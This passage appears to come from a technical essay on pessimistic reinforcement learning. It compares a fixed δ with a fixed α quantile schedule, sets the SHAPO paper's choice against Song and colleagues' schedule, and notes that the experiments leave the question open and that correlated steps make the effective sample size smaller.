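where z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the quantile α, and n is the amount of data. A designer can fix either δ or α. With δ fixed at 0.0001, and every step counted as data, α is about 33 per cent after 1,000 steps, 8 per cent after 10,000 and 4 in a million after 100,000, so the agent becomes more pessimistic. With α fixed at 5 per cent, δ falls from about 0.0014 after 1,000 steps to 0.0000014 after a million, and the adjustment all but disappears.

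*SHAPO* favours a fixed δ, on the reasoning that low pessimism early on avoids caution that "would suppress exploration", while higher pessimism later protects the agent once it has enough experience. However, an appendix to the paper recommends reducing δ as the agent gains experience. The case for a fixed δ concedes premise 3 of the separation argument, that penalising uncertainty steers an agent away from the data it needs. Song and colleagues wanted to prevent the same problem, but their schedule moves in the opposite direction, from pessimism towards optimism.

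The experiments don't settle which schedule is right. Both did better than the unmodified algorithm, and with α fixed, values as different as 1 and 40 per cent worked well. Fixing δ holds the size of the adjustment constant, but it is unclear whether pessimism then rises. The calculation treats every step as independent evidence, but successive steps in an episode are closely related, so the true n is smaller and harder to estimate.
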